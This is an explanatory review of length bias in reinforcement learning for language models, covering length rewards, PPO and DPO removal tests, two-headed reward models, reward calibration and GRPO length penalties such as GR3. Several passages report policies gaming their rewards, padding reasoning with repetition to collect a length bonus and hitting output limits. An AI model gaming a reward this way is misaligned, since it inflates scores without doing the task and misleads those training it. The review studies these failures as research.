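The length term seems to help later in training. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, format-only training stopped improving after about 15 steps. Responses got shorter under all three rewards for the first 30 steps, then grew again under the format-and-length reward while accuracy kept rising. Xin and colleagues take this as a sign that the added length was useful reasoning. They also found more words such as "wait" and "verify", but concede that more of these words do not always mean better results. In one sample response, the model repeats the same failed derivation over and over.

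Each model also got 64 attempts per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. The untrained Qwen model solved 94.0% of MATH-500 this way, and the format-and-length model solved 94.4%. On AIME they solved 63.3% and 66.7%, a difference of one problem. Training on the surrogate reward mostly made the model more likely to produce solutions it could already reach.

### Does it depend on Qwen?

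The Qwen2.5-Math results need extra caution, because almost any reward seems to improve these models. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, describes an experiment in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse under random rewards.

Researchers disagree about what causes the gains. One possible cause is clipping, which limits how far an update can move the policy and may amplify habits the model already has. Another is that Qwen had seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that training on spurious rewards moves Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. A third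 possible cause is the strength of the starting model, since the gains also appear in some models outside the Qwen family.

Xin and colleagues anticipated part of this. Their gains persisted when they disabled clipping. On AIME 2025, which came out after the Qwen2.5 models, the 7-billion-parameter model went from one correct answer out of 30 to seven with the format and length reward, and to five with the correctness reward. The gains from random rewards largely disappeared on that test. On LiveMathBench, another recent test set, the correctness reward did better, scoring 15.0% compared with 10.0% for format and length.

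The Llama, DeepSeek and Mistral rows are better evidence that the effect isn't peculiar to Qwen, but none of these models is an ordinary general-purpose base model. DeepSeek-Math and Mathstral specialise in maths, and OctoThinker is a Llama model with extra training to prepare it for reinforcement learning. Xin and colleagues expect little from their method if the starting model is weak.

How much a model gains from random rewards may depend more on its earlier training than on its model family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave two checkpoints of the same OLMo-2 model identical responses and identical random rewards. One checkpoint came from the end of pretraining, and the other from 5 billion tokens into the next stage. The later checkpoint gained more on average.

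The evidence for the length-only PPO result is narrower. It covers three datasets but only Llama-7B models from 2023, and the reward models that length-only training matched had scores strongly correlated with length. Newer reward models, whose scores follow length much less closely, might be harder to match.

### How policies game a length reward

Xin and colleagues' experiment with a linear reward shows why their length term turns downwards. The linear reward, taken from *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025), adds the response's length, as a fraction of the maximum, to its correctness score. Responses quickly reached the length limit, and by step 54 the limit was cutting off 52.9% of them. Accuracy also fell. The earlier study had warned that models exploit rewards that favour length.

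Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, tried to avoid this by making the effect of length depend on correctness. They started from Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned on long reasoning from another model. Their cosine reward is

$$R(y) = r_{\text{end}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(r_0 - r_{\text{end}})\left(1 + \cos\frac{\pi\,|y|}{L_{\max}}\right)$$

The reward changes smoothly with response length, from r₀ for an empty response toward r_end as the response approaches the limit, here 14,336 tokens. For correct answers it falls from 2 to 1, which favors shorter responses. For wrong answers it rises from −10 to 0, to encourage the policy to reason for longer when it is likely to fail. A response that hits the limit gets −10.

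Training was more stable than with a plain correctness reward, where the reasoning had grown until it exceeded the limit. But with enough training, the policy began repeating itself to lengthen its reasoning on hard questions. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, a rough sign that it was trying fewer approaches.

The reward values show why. Suppose extra tokens do nothing for a policy's chance q of being right. Going from a very short response to one just under the limit costs 1 point if the answer is correct and gains 10 if it is wrong, so the expected change is

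$$-q + 10(1 - q) = 10 - 11q$$

This is positive whenever q is below about 91%, so padding raises the expected reward on any question below that threshold. The gain is largest on the hardest questions, which agrees with Yeo and colleagues' observation that repetition got worse when training accuracy was low.

To remedy this, they penalized every token by 0.05 if it was in a 40-token sequence that had already appeared in the response. With this penalty, reasoning became shorter and test scores improved. In another run, they favored longer correct answers instead, giving the shortest a reward of 0 and the longest 10. Length then grew explosively despite the repetition penalty, and performance on some tests dropped because the model was less able to finish within the limit.

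A later, broadly similar reward does seem to steer length as intended. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) tracked correct and incorrect responses separately while training Qwen3-14B. The correct ones got shorter and the incorrect ones longer. Part of the change in the incorrect group could come from the model learning to solve the easier problems, which left harder ones in that group. The paper argues that this shift instead reduced the length gap between the groups, because the newly solved problems had long responses. The reward encourages longer incorrect responses, so their growth alone doesn't show whether the model was exploring or padding.

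## Removal: taking length out of RLHF

The length-only result doesn't show whether the learned reward also worked by making responses longer. A removal test can check this more directly. Singhal and colleagues ran removal tests at several stages of training, with the same Llama-7B models and datasets as before, so their results also help show where the pressure towards longer responses comes from.

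### During reinforcement learning

They made four changes to PPO, one at a time:

- A stronger KL penalty, the same one as in their analysis of reward gains. Still larger values prevented training from converging.
- Reward scaling, which subtracts a running average from the reward and divides by a running standard deviation. This changes the size of the rewards but not which responses in a batch score higher.
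- Dropping long outputs. If a response exceeded a limit of 24 tokens above the SFT model's approximate average, they replaced it with another response from the batch, so that no update encouraged it.
- An explicit length penalty, which replaces the reward R with

$$R' = R + \left(1 - \frac{|y|}{N}\right)\sigma$$

Here N is roughly the SFT model's average length (100 tokens for WebGPT, 200 for Stack and 50 for RLCD), and σ is a moving average of the standard deviation of the rewards in a batch. The score of an N-token response is unchanged, and every additional N tokens lower the score by σ.

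Each cell below gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO as judged by the simulated annotators. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
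| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Dropping long outputs | 127, 48% | failed | failed |

On WebGPT, standard PPO added 130 tokens to the average response. Reward scaling removed 102 of them, and its 49% win rate against standard PPO is a statistical tie. If the annotators favour long responses, the shorter ones tied despite that bias. Most of the length that PPO added was therefore padding, as far as these annotators could tell. The length-only policy also supports this, since it nearly matched PPO's win rate with 118 tokens.

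On the other two datasets, every successful change lost to standard PPO, probably because the policy learned less from the reward in general rather than because its responses were shorter. The stronger KL penalty, which limits everything the policy might learn, useful or not, lost by about as much while hardly changing the length. On RLCD, its responses were even three tokens longer than standard PPO's.

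The length penalty is the most direct of the four changes, and it failed on two of three datasets. Singhal and colleagues take this as a sign of how much PPO depends on length, because if a reward model scores mostly by length and the penalty cancels that part of the score, the policy has little left to learn from. They had similar failures with other versions, such as a penalty that starts only beyond a threshold.

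Where training did converge, responses were still longer than the SFT model's in every case, and length accounted for about the same share of the reward gain as under standard PPO. The changes reduced how far the policy moved towards longer responses, but didn't redirect it to other features.

### In the preference data

The simplest change to the preference data is to balance it by length. Singhal and colleagues sorted the preference pairs into 10-token bins by the difference in length between the two responses. If, for example, pairs whose preferred response was 20 tokens longer outnumbered pairs whose preferred response was 20 tokens shorter, they discarded pairs from the larger group until the two groups were equal. Always picking the longer response then does no better than chance on the training data.

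They also tried adding training data. For a given prompt, they took the response that had lost its comparison and labelled it as preferred over a randomly chosen response to a different prompt. Even a poor answer to a question should be better than an answer to another question, so these pairs train the reward model to favour relevance. The pairs increased the training data by 25% and did not target length.

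The table gives the accuracy of the resulting reward models, the within-prompt correlation of their scores with length, and the outcome of PPO. Win rates are again measured against standard PPO.

| Dataset | Training pairs | Accuracy | Correlation | Tokens after PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Original | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT | Balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | not reported | not reported |
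| WebGPT | With random pairs | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack | Original | 70.0% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack | Balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack | With random pairs | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
| RLCD | Original | 80.0% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD | Balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD | With random pairs | 80.0% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

Balancing eliminated the correlation on WebGPT but barely changed it on RLCD. On WebGPT it also removed most of the reward model's accuracy, which suggests that this model had learned little from the labels except length.

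Stack is the dataset where this worked. The policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than the SFT model it started from, and beat standard PPO 57% of the time. Some of those wins may have come from standard PPO's answers being cut off, since they run up against the output limit on Stack. That can't be the main explanation, because the policy trained with random pairs ran up against the same limit and still beat standard PPO 58% of the time. The two policies differ in average length by more than 100 tokens but improve on standard PPO by about the same amount, and both were trained with a reward model that depends less on length.

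The balanced Stack model was also eight points less accurate than the original but still produced the better policy. As with FiMi-RM, part of the apparent loss comes from test pairs that still favour longer responses.

Random pairs did nearly as well on WebGPT, where they halved the correlation and removed 91 of PPO's 130 extra tokens with no measurable loss. On RLCD they also reduced the correlation, but the policy wrote more than before and did worse. Singhal and colleagues also tried selecting about half of the training pairs by the reward model's confidence. This lowered accuracy on all three datasets and never beat standard PPO.

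Although these results are uneven, Singhal and colleagues conclude that the reward model is the main source of the length increase. None of their changes to PPO brought responses back to the starting length, but a different reward model did on Stack. In their harmlessness experiment, PPO did not lengthen responses, which shows that the algorithm doesn't add length on its own.

### In the reward model

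If the reward model is the source, researchers could keep all the preference data and change how the model learns from it. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, trained a reward model with two outputs, or heads, on top of one shared network. The first head's score, r^Q, is meant to capture quality, and the second's, r^L, length. The Bradley-Terry loss applies to the sum of the scores, so the heads have to explain the human choices jointly. A second loss separates them:

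$$\left|\rho\left(r^Q, |y|\right)\right| - \rho\left(r^L, |y|\right)$$

where ρ is the Pearson correlation over a training batch. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no linear relation to length and the length score follows it perfectly. A third loss discourages the two heads from reading the same features of the shared network. After training, the researchers discard the length head and use only r^Q for reinforcement learning.

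The idea is that length will always explain part of the human choices, so a separate head captures that part and the quality head doesn't have to.

They fitted this model to 22,065 comparisons from OpenAssistant, a dataset of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy was 69.2%, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model. That is a small loss, given that the longer response was preferred in 66% of the test pairs.

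However, even with a correlation near zero, the quality head's accuracy still depended on which response was longer. It scored the preferred response higher in 82.4% of pairs where that response was the longer one, but in only 45.4% where it was the shorter one. The ordinary model's figures were 86.8% and 39.3%, so most of the gap remained. One likely reason is that ρ is computed over a whole batch of responses to many different prompts. Scores can be uncorrelated with length across a batch and still tend to be higher for the longer of two responses to the same prompt. Another likely reason is that the longer response really is better in many of these pairs, in which case some gap should remain.

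The trained policies are a better test of the method than the reward model's accuracy. *ODIN* trained many policies under different settings and plotted each one's score from a GPT-4 judge against its average length, to avoid comparing long responses with short ones. The upper edge of the plot, called the Pareto front, shows the best score a method achieved at each length. The SFT model, Vicuna-7B, wrote 220 tokens on average. From 210 tokens upwards, the front for the two-headed reward model was always above the front for the ordinary one. This held for both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm, even though the ordinary reward model had a larger search budget and extra techniques, including a length penalty.

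Eight college students also compared responses from the best policies at three matched lengths. They preferred the two-headed model's policies at every length, by a wider margin as the responses got longer. The study is small, with 60 prompts per comparison, but matching the lengths rules out a simple preference for longer responses. At equal length, the reward that depended less on length produced better responses, which means that the ordinary reward had directed some of the policy's training toward length at the expense of quality.

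In the same experiments, training with a hand-tuned penalty of α per token succeeded and raised the front, though by less than the two heads did. Singhal and colleagues' failures may therefore be due to their formula and datasets rather than to length penalties in general.

A fixed penalty does have a built-in weakness. To remove the linear relation between reward and length, it has to equal

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{Cov}(R, |y|)}{\text{Var}(|y|)}$$

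In a made-up example, rewards have a standard deviation of 1, lengths have a standard deviation of 50 tokens, and their correlation is 0.72. The right penalty is then 0.72/50 per token, or about 1.4 points per 100 tokens. If training later narrows the standard deviation of lengths to 25 tokens and the correlation stays the same, the right penalty doubles. Both the correlation and the spread of lengths shift as the policy changes, so a constant penalty doesn't stay correct.

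### After the reward model is trained

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct the scores of an existing reward model without retraining it. They assume that a score is the sum of the response's true quality and a bonus that depends only on its length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

To estimate b, the method averages the scores of responses of about the same length in a large scored set. The better version fits a smooth curve through the scores, giving more weight to nearby lengths and less to outliers. Subtracting the curve's value from each score gives the calibrated reward. Unlike a fixed penalty per token, the curve can be steep for short responses and flat for long ones.

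Suppose, as a made-up example, that responses of 1,500 characters score 2.2 on average and responses of 500 characters score 1.0. (Huang and colleagues measure length in characters.) A 1,500-character response scores 2.5 and a 500-character response scores 1.6. The long response leads by 0.9, but the difference in length predicts a lead of 1.2, so after calibration the short response wins by 0.3.

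The researchers state that their method assumes the true difference in quality between responses of any two lengths averages zero. If longer answers are better on average in the data, the curve includes that advantage and the calibration removes it along with the bias. For instance, the assumption would be a poor fit for a collection whose short responses came mostly from weak models.

On RewardBench, where reward models identify the better of two responses, calibration raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points. A fixed penalty of 0.001 per character raised it by 2.18. The effect of calibration on individual models ranged from a loss of 1.02 points to a gain of 9.22, and models with a stronger length bias gained more.

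Huang and colleagues then sampled five responses to each of about 60,000 instructions, ranked them by calibrated reward, and trained language models on the resulting preference pairs. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval improved for all four combinations of language model and reward model they tried. This is encouraging, but this win rate and the calibration rest on a similar assumption, since both estimate an effect of length from a pool of responses and subtract it. The RewardBench result is stronger evidence because its labels don't depend on a length correction.

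### Without a separate reward model

The training step in that experiment was direct preference optimization (DPO), which many developers of open models use instead of PPO. DPO has the same problem even though it has no separate reward model and generates no responses during training.

DPO starts from the same objective as RLHF, a reward minus a KL penalty. The best policy for that objective has a known formula, and solving the formula for the reward gives

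$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

plus a term that is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels out of every comparison. The policy thus contains a reward model: a response has a high implicit reward if the policy has become more likely than the SFT model to write it. Substituting this reward into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that one can minimise directly on the preference pairs:

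$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where y_w is the preferred response, y_l the rejected one, and σ the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model.

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, used DPO to train the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on two datasets in which preferred responses are only slightly longer than rejected ones. The averages are 79.6 and 75.7 tokens in Anthropic's dialogue data, and 37.9 and 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. The trained models nevertheless wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. Singhal and colleagues found that DPO also lengthened responses on all three of their datasets, though less than PPO did. On WebGPT, for example, responses grew from 100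 tokens to 164 with DPO and to 230 with PPO.

To find out why, Park and colleagues calculated the implicit reward of responses in the preference data and of responses the trained policy wrote. Length had little or no relation to the reward in the first set, but explained 30% to 46% of its variance in the second. That is a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68, close to what Singhal and colleagues measured for ordinary reward models, although Singhal and colleagues' figures are within prompts.

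The training pairs constrain the implicit reward only at the lengths they contain. A slight tendency to favour longer responses barely increases the training loss at those lengths, but it also makes the policy more likely to write responses longer than typical training examples, where there are no labels to correct it. Since DPO never samples from the policy, no person or reward model marks down these overlong responses during training.

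*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the loss itself is partly responsible, because DPO's optimisation is sensitive to length. This is plausible because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so a long response can contribute more to the loss than a short one with the same change per token. The paper modifies DPO to reduce the influence of the surplus tokens on the likelihood, and reports outputs 10% to 40% shorter with better performance. If the argument is right, even perfectly balanced preference data wouldn't stop DPO from favouring length.

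Park and colleagues' own remedy is to put a length penalty of α per token into the original objective and repeat the derivation. The only change to the loss is an extra term inside the logistic function:

$$\alpha\,|y_w| - \alpha\,|y_l|$$

The term contains nothing the policy can change, so it acts as a weight on the pair, even though it seems to reward the preferred response for being longer. With α = 0.01 and a policy that has not yet moved from the SFT model, a preferred response that is 100 tokens longer makes the term +1. The loss is then computed as if the pair were partly solved, and the pair's weight in the update falls from 0.50 to 0.27. If the preferred response is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73, so the policy learns most from the pairs in which the shorter response won.

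With this term, responses stayed much closer to the SFT model's length. When GPT-4 compared them with the preferred responses in the data, the win rates were slightly higher than ordinary DPO's for dialogue and slightly lower for summaries, but neither difference was significant. GPT-4 is known to rate long answers higher, so keeping the win rate steady with much shorter responses is a good result.

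The paper's headline figure, an improvement of up to 20% at equal length, is less informative because it compares the regularised policies with ordinary DPO policies that had learned less overall. A large β (0.5) kept those ordinary policies close to the SFT model, which is also why they stayed short. The comparison does show that a policy can move far from the SFT model without writing more, because the regularised policies had the larger KL divergence at equal length.

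During training on the dialogue data, ordinary DPO almost doubled the length of responses within the first tenth of the first pass. Its win rate peaked there, while length and KL divergence kept rising. The regularised run improved steadily over two passes and ended with a higher win rate than ordinary DPO, about half the length, and less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that ordinary DPO learns the length shortcut first and then fails to learn subtler features, which would mean that the shortcut lowers quality as well as wasting tokens. They tested this at one model size.

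Their regularisation term counteracts the length bias but does not remove it. Under strong regularisation, the implicit reward favoured shorter responses in the preference data but still favoured longer ones among the policy's own outputs.

### Do the 2023 findings hold for current models?

Most of this evidence comes from models with 7 billion parameters or fewer and reward models that are now several years old. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, ran a removal test on newer models. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, with reasoning mode off, using GRPO against Skywork-Reward-V2, a 2025 reward model, on prompts from Chatbot Arena users. In a second run, they multiplied each reward by a factor that shrinks as a response gets longer relative to its group's average length.

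They evaluated the policies on AlpacaEval and on Arena-Hard, another benchmark in which a language model judges pairs of responses. Only the AlpacaEval scores, which are length-controlled win rates, are corrected for length.

| | Arena-Hard score | Tokens | AlpacaEval win rate | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Plain GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
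| GRPO with length rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Plain GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| GRPO with length rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Plain GRPO still doubled the length of responses on Arena-Hard, but the gains did not depend on the extra length. The 8-billion-parameter model improved by 13.4 points with plain GRPO and by 15.6 with rescaling, which left its responses only seven tokens longer than before training. The Arena-Hard scores were not corrected for length, which strengthens this result. Any bias in the judge towards longer responses would have favoured the plain GRPO model, which still scored lower.

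The smaller model's results show how much the choice of judge can matter. After plain GRPO, its Arena-Hard score rose by 19.2 points, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell by 6.2 points. Its AlpacaEval responses had become 2.7 times as long, so the length correction probably accounts for much of the disagreement, though the two benchmarks also use different prompts. The regression used for the correction may also overcorrect when lengths differ this much. With rescaling, both scores rose, and the comparison no longer involves a large length correction.

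The rescaling in these chat runs was very weak. It cut the reward of a response twice as long as the group's average by only about 0.13% relative to a response of average length. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so a difference that small can still determine which of eight nearly equal responses training favours. If it was enough to prevent the doubling, the extra thousand tokens can't have raised the reward model's score much.

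That would fit the weak correlations between reward and length that Fein and colleagues measured in newer reward models, several of them also from the Skywork series. A slight preference for length, applied over hundreds of updates, may double response length even if it barely affects the score. Li and colleagues attribute the growth to the reward model's preference for verbosity, but their runs don't separate this from other possible causes, such as the way GRPO weights long responses.

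"RLHF gains are mostly length" therefore combines two claims. The first, that reinforcement learning on a learned reward makes chat models wordier unless something prevents it, is still true. The second, that the improvement consists of the added words, was reasonable for WebGPT in 2023, where the reward model had learned little besides length, but already doubtful for Stack, where a better reward model led to shorter and better answers. It is false for Qwen3-8B on these benchmarks, where essentially the whole gain remained when responses kept their original length.

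The new result also has limits. It comes from the team that proposed the rescaling method, the models were all from one family and had already been trained extensively, and all the judges were language models. Length is only one surface feature, too. Huang and colleagues found that their calibration worked on markdown-style formatting as well, so a policy that can no longer gain by writing more might still gain by adding headings and bullet points. Neither length control nor a matched token count would detect this.

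## How length penalties for reasoning models work

The rescaling that kept the Qwen3 chat models brief is one of many length penalties. Researchers designed most of the others for reasoning models, where there is no reward model to debias. A typical penalty takes the correctness reward R, which is 1 or 0, and adds a length term S with a weight λ:

$$R' = R + \lambda S$$

A seemingly harmless penalty can have drastic effects under GRPO because the algorithm divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards when it turns R′ into an advantage.

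### Fixed limits and requested lengths

The simplest penalty is truncation. A response longer than a limit of L tokens gets a reward of zero, even if it was about to reach the right answer. Length below the limit doesn't affect the reward. *ThinkPrune* (2025) tightens the limit in stages, for example from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000.

*DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, replaces the sudden cut-off with a ramp over the last C tokens. Li and colleagues give its length term as

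$$S = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L - C \\[1ex] \dfrac{(L - C) - |y|}{C} & L - C < |y| \le L \\[1ex] -1 & |y| > L \end{cases}$$

With a limit of 16,000 tokens and a ramp of 4,000, a response of 14,000 tokens loses half a point when λ is 1.

In *L1* (2025), Aggarwal and Welleck put the desired length n in the prompt so that a user can choose it. When the prompt asks for an exact length, the length term is S = −||y| − n|, where |y| is the length of the response. This penalises a response for being either shorter or longer than n. A second version treats n as a maximum.

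### Comparison with other responses

A fixed length limit is the same for simple arithmetic and competition problems. Many penalties instead compare a response's length with the lengths of the other responses in its GRPO group.

The Kimi k1.5 penalty (2025) places each response between the shortest and the longest in its group:

$$S = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{|y| - \ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max} - \ell_{\min}}$$

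The length reward ranges from +0.5 for the shortest response to −0.5 for the longest. A correct response gets this reward whether it is positive or negative. A wrong response gets the reward only when it is negative, so a short wrong guess earns no bonus.

Arora and Zanette (2025) penalise only correct responses, a restriction known as gating. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, write their reward as

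$$R' = R\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{|y| - \mu}{s}\right)\right)$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to that question, and σ is the logistic function. Every wrong response scores 0.

ALP (2025), short for adaptive length penalty, adjusts the price of a token to the difficulty of the question:

$$R' = R - \beta\,|y|\,\max\left(p, \tfrac{1}{G}\right)$$

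Here p is the pass rate, the share of the group's G responses that are correct. In a group of 16, the penalty per token is 16 times as large when all the responses are correct as when only one is.

### Why a tiny penalty can dominate

Suppose a group has four responses, all correct, of 1,000, 1,100, 1,200 and 1,300 tokens, and the reward is 1 − λ|y|. Their average length is 1,150 tokens and the standard deviation is 112. The shortest response scores 150λ above the average reward, and the standard deviation of the rewards is 112λ, so its advantage is

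$$\frac{150\lambda}{112\lambda} = +1.34$$

The other three get +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The λ cancels, apart from the small constant that keeps the denominator above zero, so a penalty of one point per thousand tokens has practically the same effect on this group as a penalty of a thousandth of a point. By comparison, on a question that the policy gets right half the time, a correct answer gets an advantage of +1 when there is no length penalty. Lowering λ weakens the penalty where correct and wrong answers are mixed, but not on problems the policy has already solved.

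This may explain a failure in Li and colleagues' tests. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 800 steps with Arora and Zanette's penalty. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 87.2% under plain GRPO, 76.0% with a penalty coefficient of 0.01, and 60.5% with a coefficient of 0.2. The smaller coefficient lowered accuracy by 11 points even though it can remove at most 1% of the reward. Accuracy did not fall on AIME 2024, which is much harder. When asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model once wrote a single line of faulty arithmetic and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

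Li and colleagues attribute the failure to the division by s inside the penalty. On an easy question, the correct responses have nearly the same length, so s is close to zero and dividing by it turns a difference of a few tokens into an extreme value. Two correct responses of 1,000 and 1,002 tokens receive the same pair of penalties as two of 4,000 and 8,000. But the worked example shows that GRPO's own division by the standard deviation would have much the same effect even without s. Nohara and colleagues call Arora and Zanette's method RLOO-LP, after a different algorithm, RLOO. That algorithm compares each response with the average of the others and does not divide by the standard deviation. Li and colleagues ran their experiments with GRPO, so the failure may come from combining the penalty with GRPO rather than from the penalty formula itself.

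The same cancellation can occur when every response is wrong. If the four responses above were all wrong, the Kimi k1.5 penalty would give them advantages of +0.82, +0.82, 0 and −1.63. The policy would learn to give shorter wrong answers on problems where it may need to reason for longer. When Li and colleagues tried this penalty, training collapsed, and they left its results out of their comparison. They attributed the collapse to the ungated length term, which is consistent with this calculation, but a failure in one setup doesn't show that the penalty fails in others.

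Methods differ in how they treat problems for which every sampled response is correct. Li and colleagues discard groups in which every response has the maximum reward, and *SmartThinker* (2026), described below, also gets no training signal from them. *Anti-Length Shift* does use fully correct groups, but shortens only the longest responses in them. Both choices are defensible. These groups are the safest place to save tokens because there is nothing left to learn about correctness, but they are also where GRPO amplifies a length penalty most.

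### When a wrong guess beats a correct answer

Suppose a group has two correct responses, of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, and two wrong ones of 1,000 tokens each. The penalty subtracts 0.15 per 1,000 tokens. The longer correct response scores 1 − 1.20 = −0.20, which is lower than the −0.15 each wrong one scores. The table gives each response's score and, after the comma, its advantage under four rewards.

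| | Correct, 4,000 tokens | Correct, 8,000 tokens | Each wrong response, 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 1, +1.00 | 1, +1.00 | 0, −1.00 |
| Penalty on all responses | 0.40, +1.73 | −0.20, −0.71 | −0.15, −0.51 |
| Penalty on correct responses only | 0.40, +1.61 | −0.20, −1.15 | 0, −0.23 |
| GR3, α = 0.33 | 0.73, +1.22 | 0.57, +0.75 | 0, −0.99 |

Under the ordinary penalty, training lowers the probability of the long correct response more than it lowers the probability of the wrong guesses. If only a long derivation reliably solves the problem, the policy is losing the ability to solve it. Gating makes this worse because it removes the length penalty from wrong responses.

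Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SmartThinker*, work out the highest price that avoids this. If r is the length term before weighting, which is zero for wrong responses and zero or negative for correct ones, every correct response keeps an advantage of at least zero as long as

$$\lambda \le \frac{\text{share of wrong responses}}{\text{mean}(r) - \min(r)}$$

In the example with gating, r is −4, −8, 0 and 0 in thousands of tokens. The mean is −3 and the minimum is −8, a difference of 5, so the limit is 0.5/5, or 0.10 per 1,000 tokens. The weight of 0.15 was 50% above that limit. *SmartThinker* recalculates the limit for every group and uses it as the weight, which falls to zero when every response is correct.

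The method also penalises only tokens beyond an estimated best length. It assumes that the lengths of all responses to a question follow a normal distribution with mean μ₁ and variance σ₁², and those of the correct responses another with μ₂ and σ₂². If the correct lengths vary less, the chance of being correct peaks at

$$\ell^{\text{opt}} = \mu_2 - (\mu_1 - \mu_2)\,\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2}$$

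For instance, if all responses average 6,000 tokens with a standard deviation of 3,000, and the correct ones average 5,000 with a standard deviation of 2,000, the estimate is 4,200. Hu and colleagues concede that the assumption is highly idealised. With groups of eight, the variance estimates are also bound to be rough.

DRPO (2025) protects correct responses differently. As Nohara and colleagues describe it, the method gives each correct response a weight of exp((1 − |y|/C)/λ), where C is the maximum length, and normalises these weights among the correct responses only. A correct response therefore always receives some positive signal, however long it is. With C = 16,000 and λ = 1, the shorter correct response in the example would receive 56% of the positive signal and the longer one 44%.

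### Multiplying by a length factor

Li and colleagues call their rescaling method group relative reward rescaling, or GR3. Its formula is

$$R' = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,|y| / \bar{\ell}}$$

where ℓ̄ is the average length of the whole group. In the example ℓ̄ is 3,500 tokens, and both correct responses keep a clearly positive advantage. The shorter one still gets more, so the policy has a reason to be brief, but no amount of brevity can raise a wrong answer above zero.

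The difference between adding and multiplying is easiest to see before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. With μ for an average over the group, an additive reward differs from its average by

$$(R - \mu_R) + \lambda(S - \mu_S)$$

The length part has the same weight λ for every response, right or wrong. A policy can therefore gain by becoming shorter even if it does not become more accurate. For a multiplicative reward RS, the difference is

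$$R(S - \mu_S) + \mu_S(R - \mu_R) - \text{Cov}(R, S)$$

In the multiplicative form, R multiplies the length term, so that term is zero for a wrong response. Li and colleagues found that the task reward kept rising with this form, whereas with additive shaping, responses shortened rapidly and the task reward fell at every λ they tried.

When the reward is only ever 0 or 1, multiplication is the same as gating, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. Arora and Zanette's reward is also multiplicative. The long correct response in the table keeps a positive reward under GR3 because GR3's factor can never reach zero, whereas 1 − 0.15 per 1,000 tokens can fall below it. Multiplication does have an advantage when the reward is continuous, as in the chat experiments, because there is no sharp line between right and wrong at which to switch a gate on. Li and colleagues tried several gate thresholds in those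 experiments, and all of them earned less reward than plain GRPO and produced overly short responses.

GR3 can also give a correct response a negative advantage. For example, a group of 16 might have 14 correct responses of 4,000 tokens, one correct response of 8,000, and one wrong response of 4,000. The long correct response scores 0.62 and the group average is 0.71, so its advantage is negative. Li and colleagues prove that when nearly all responses in a group are correct, at least one correct response must have a negative advantage, however small α is, because a group's advantages sum to zero.

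They settle for protecting a typical correct response. A response with the maximum reward and average length should score at least the group average:

$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1 + \alpha} \ge \mu_{R'}$$

Early in training, they measure how often this holds for several values of α and choose the largest value for which it almost always holds, for example 99.9% of the time. This gave 0.33 for maths, about 250 times the value they used for chat. With α at 1.0, GR3 behaved much like an ordinary length penalty, with much shorter responses and smaller gains in accuracy.

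### Diluted baselines and unequal difficulty

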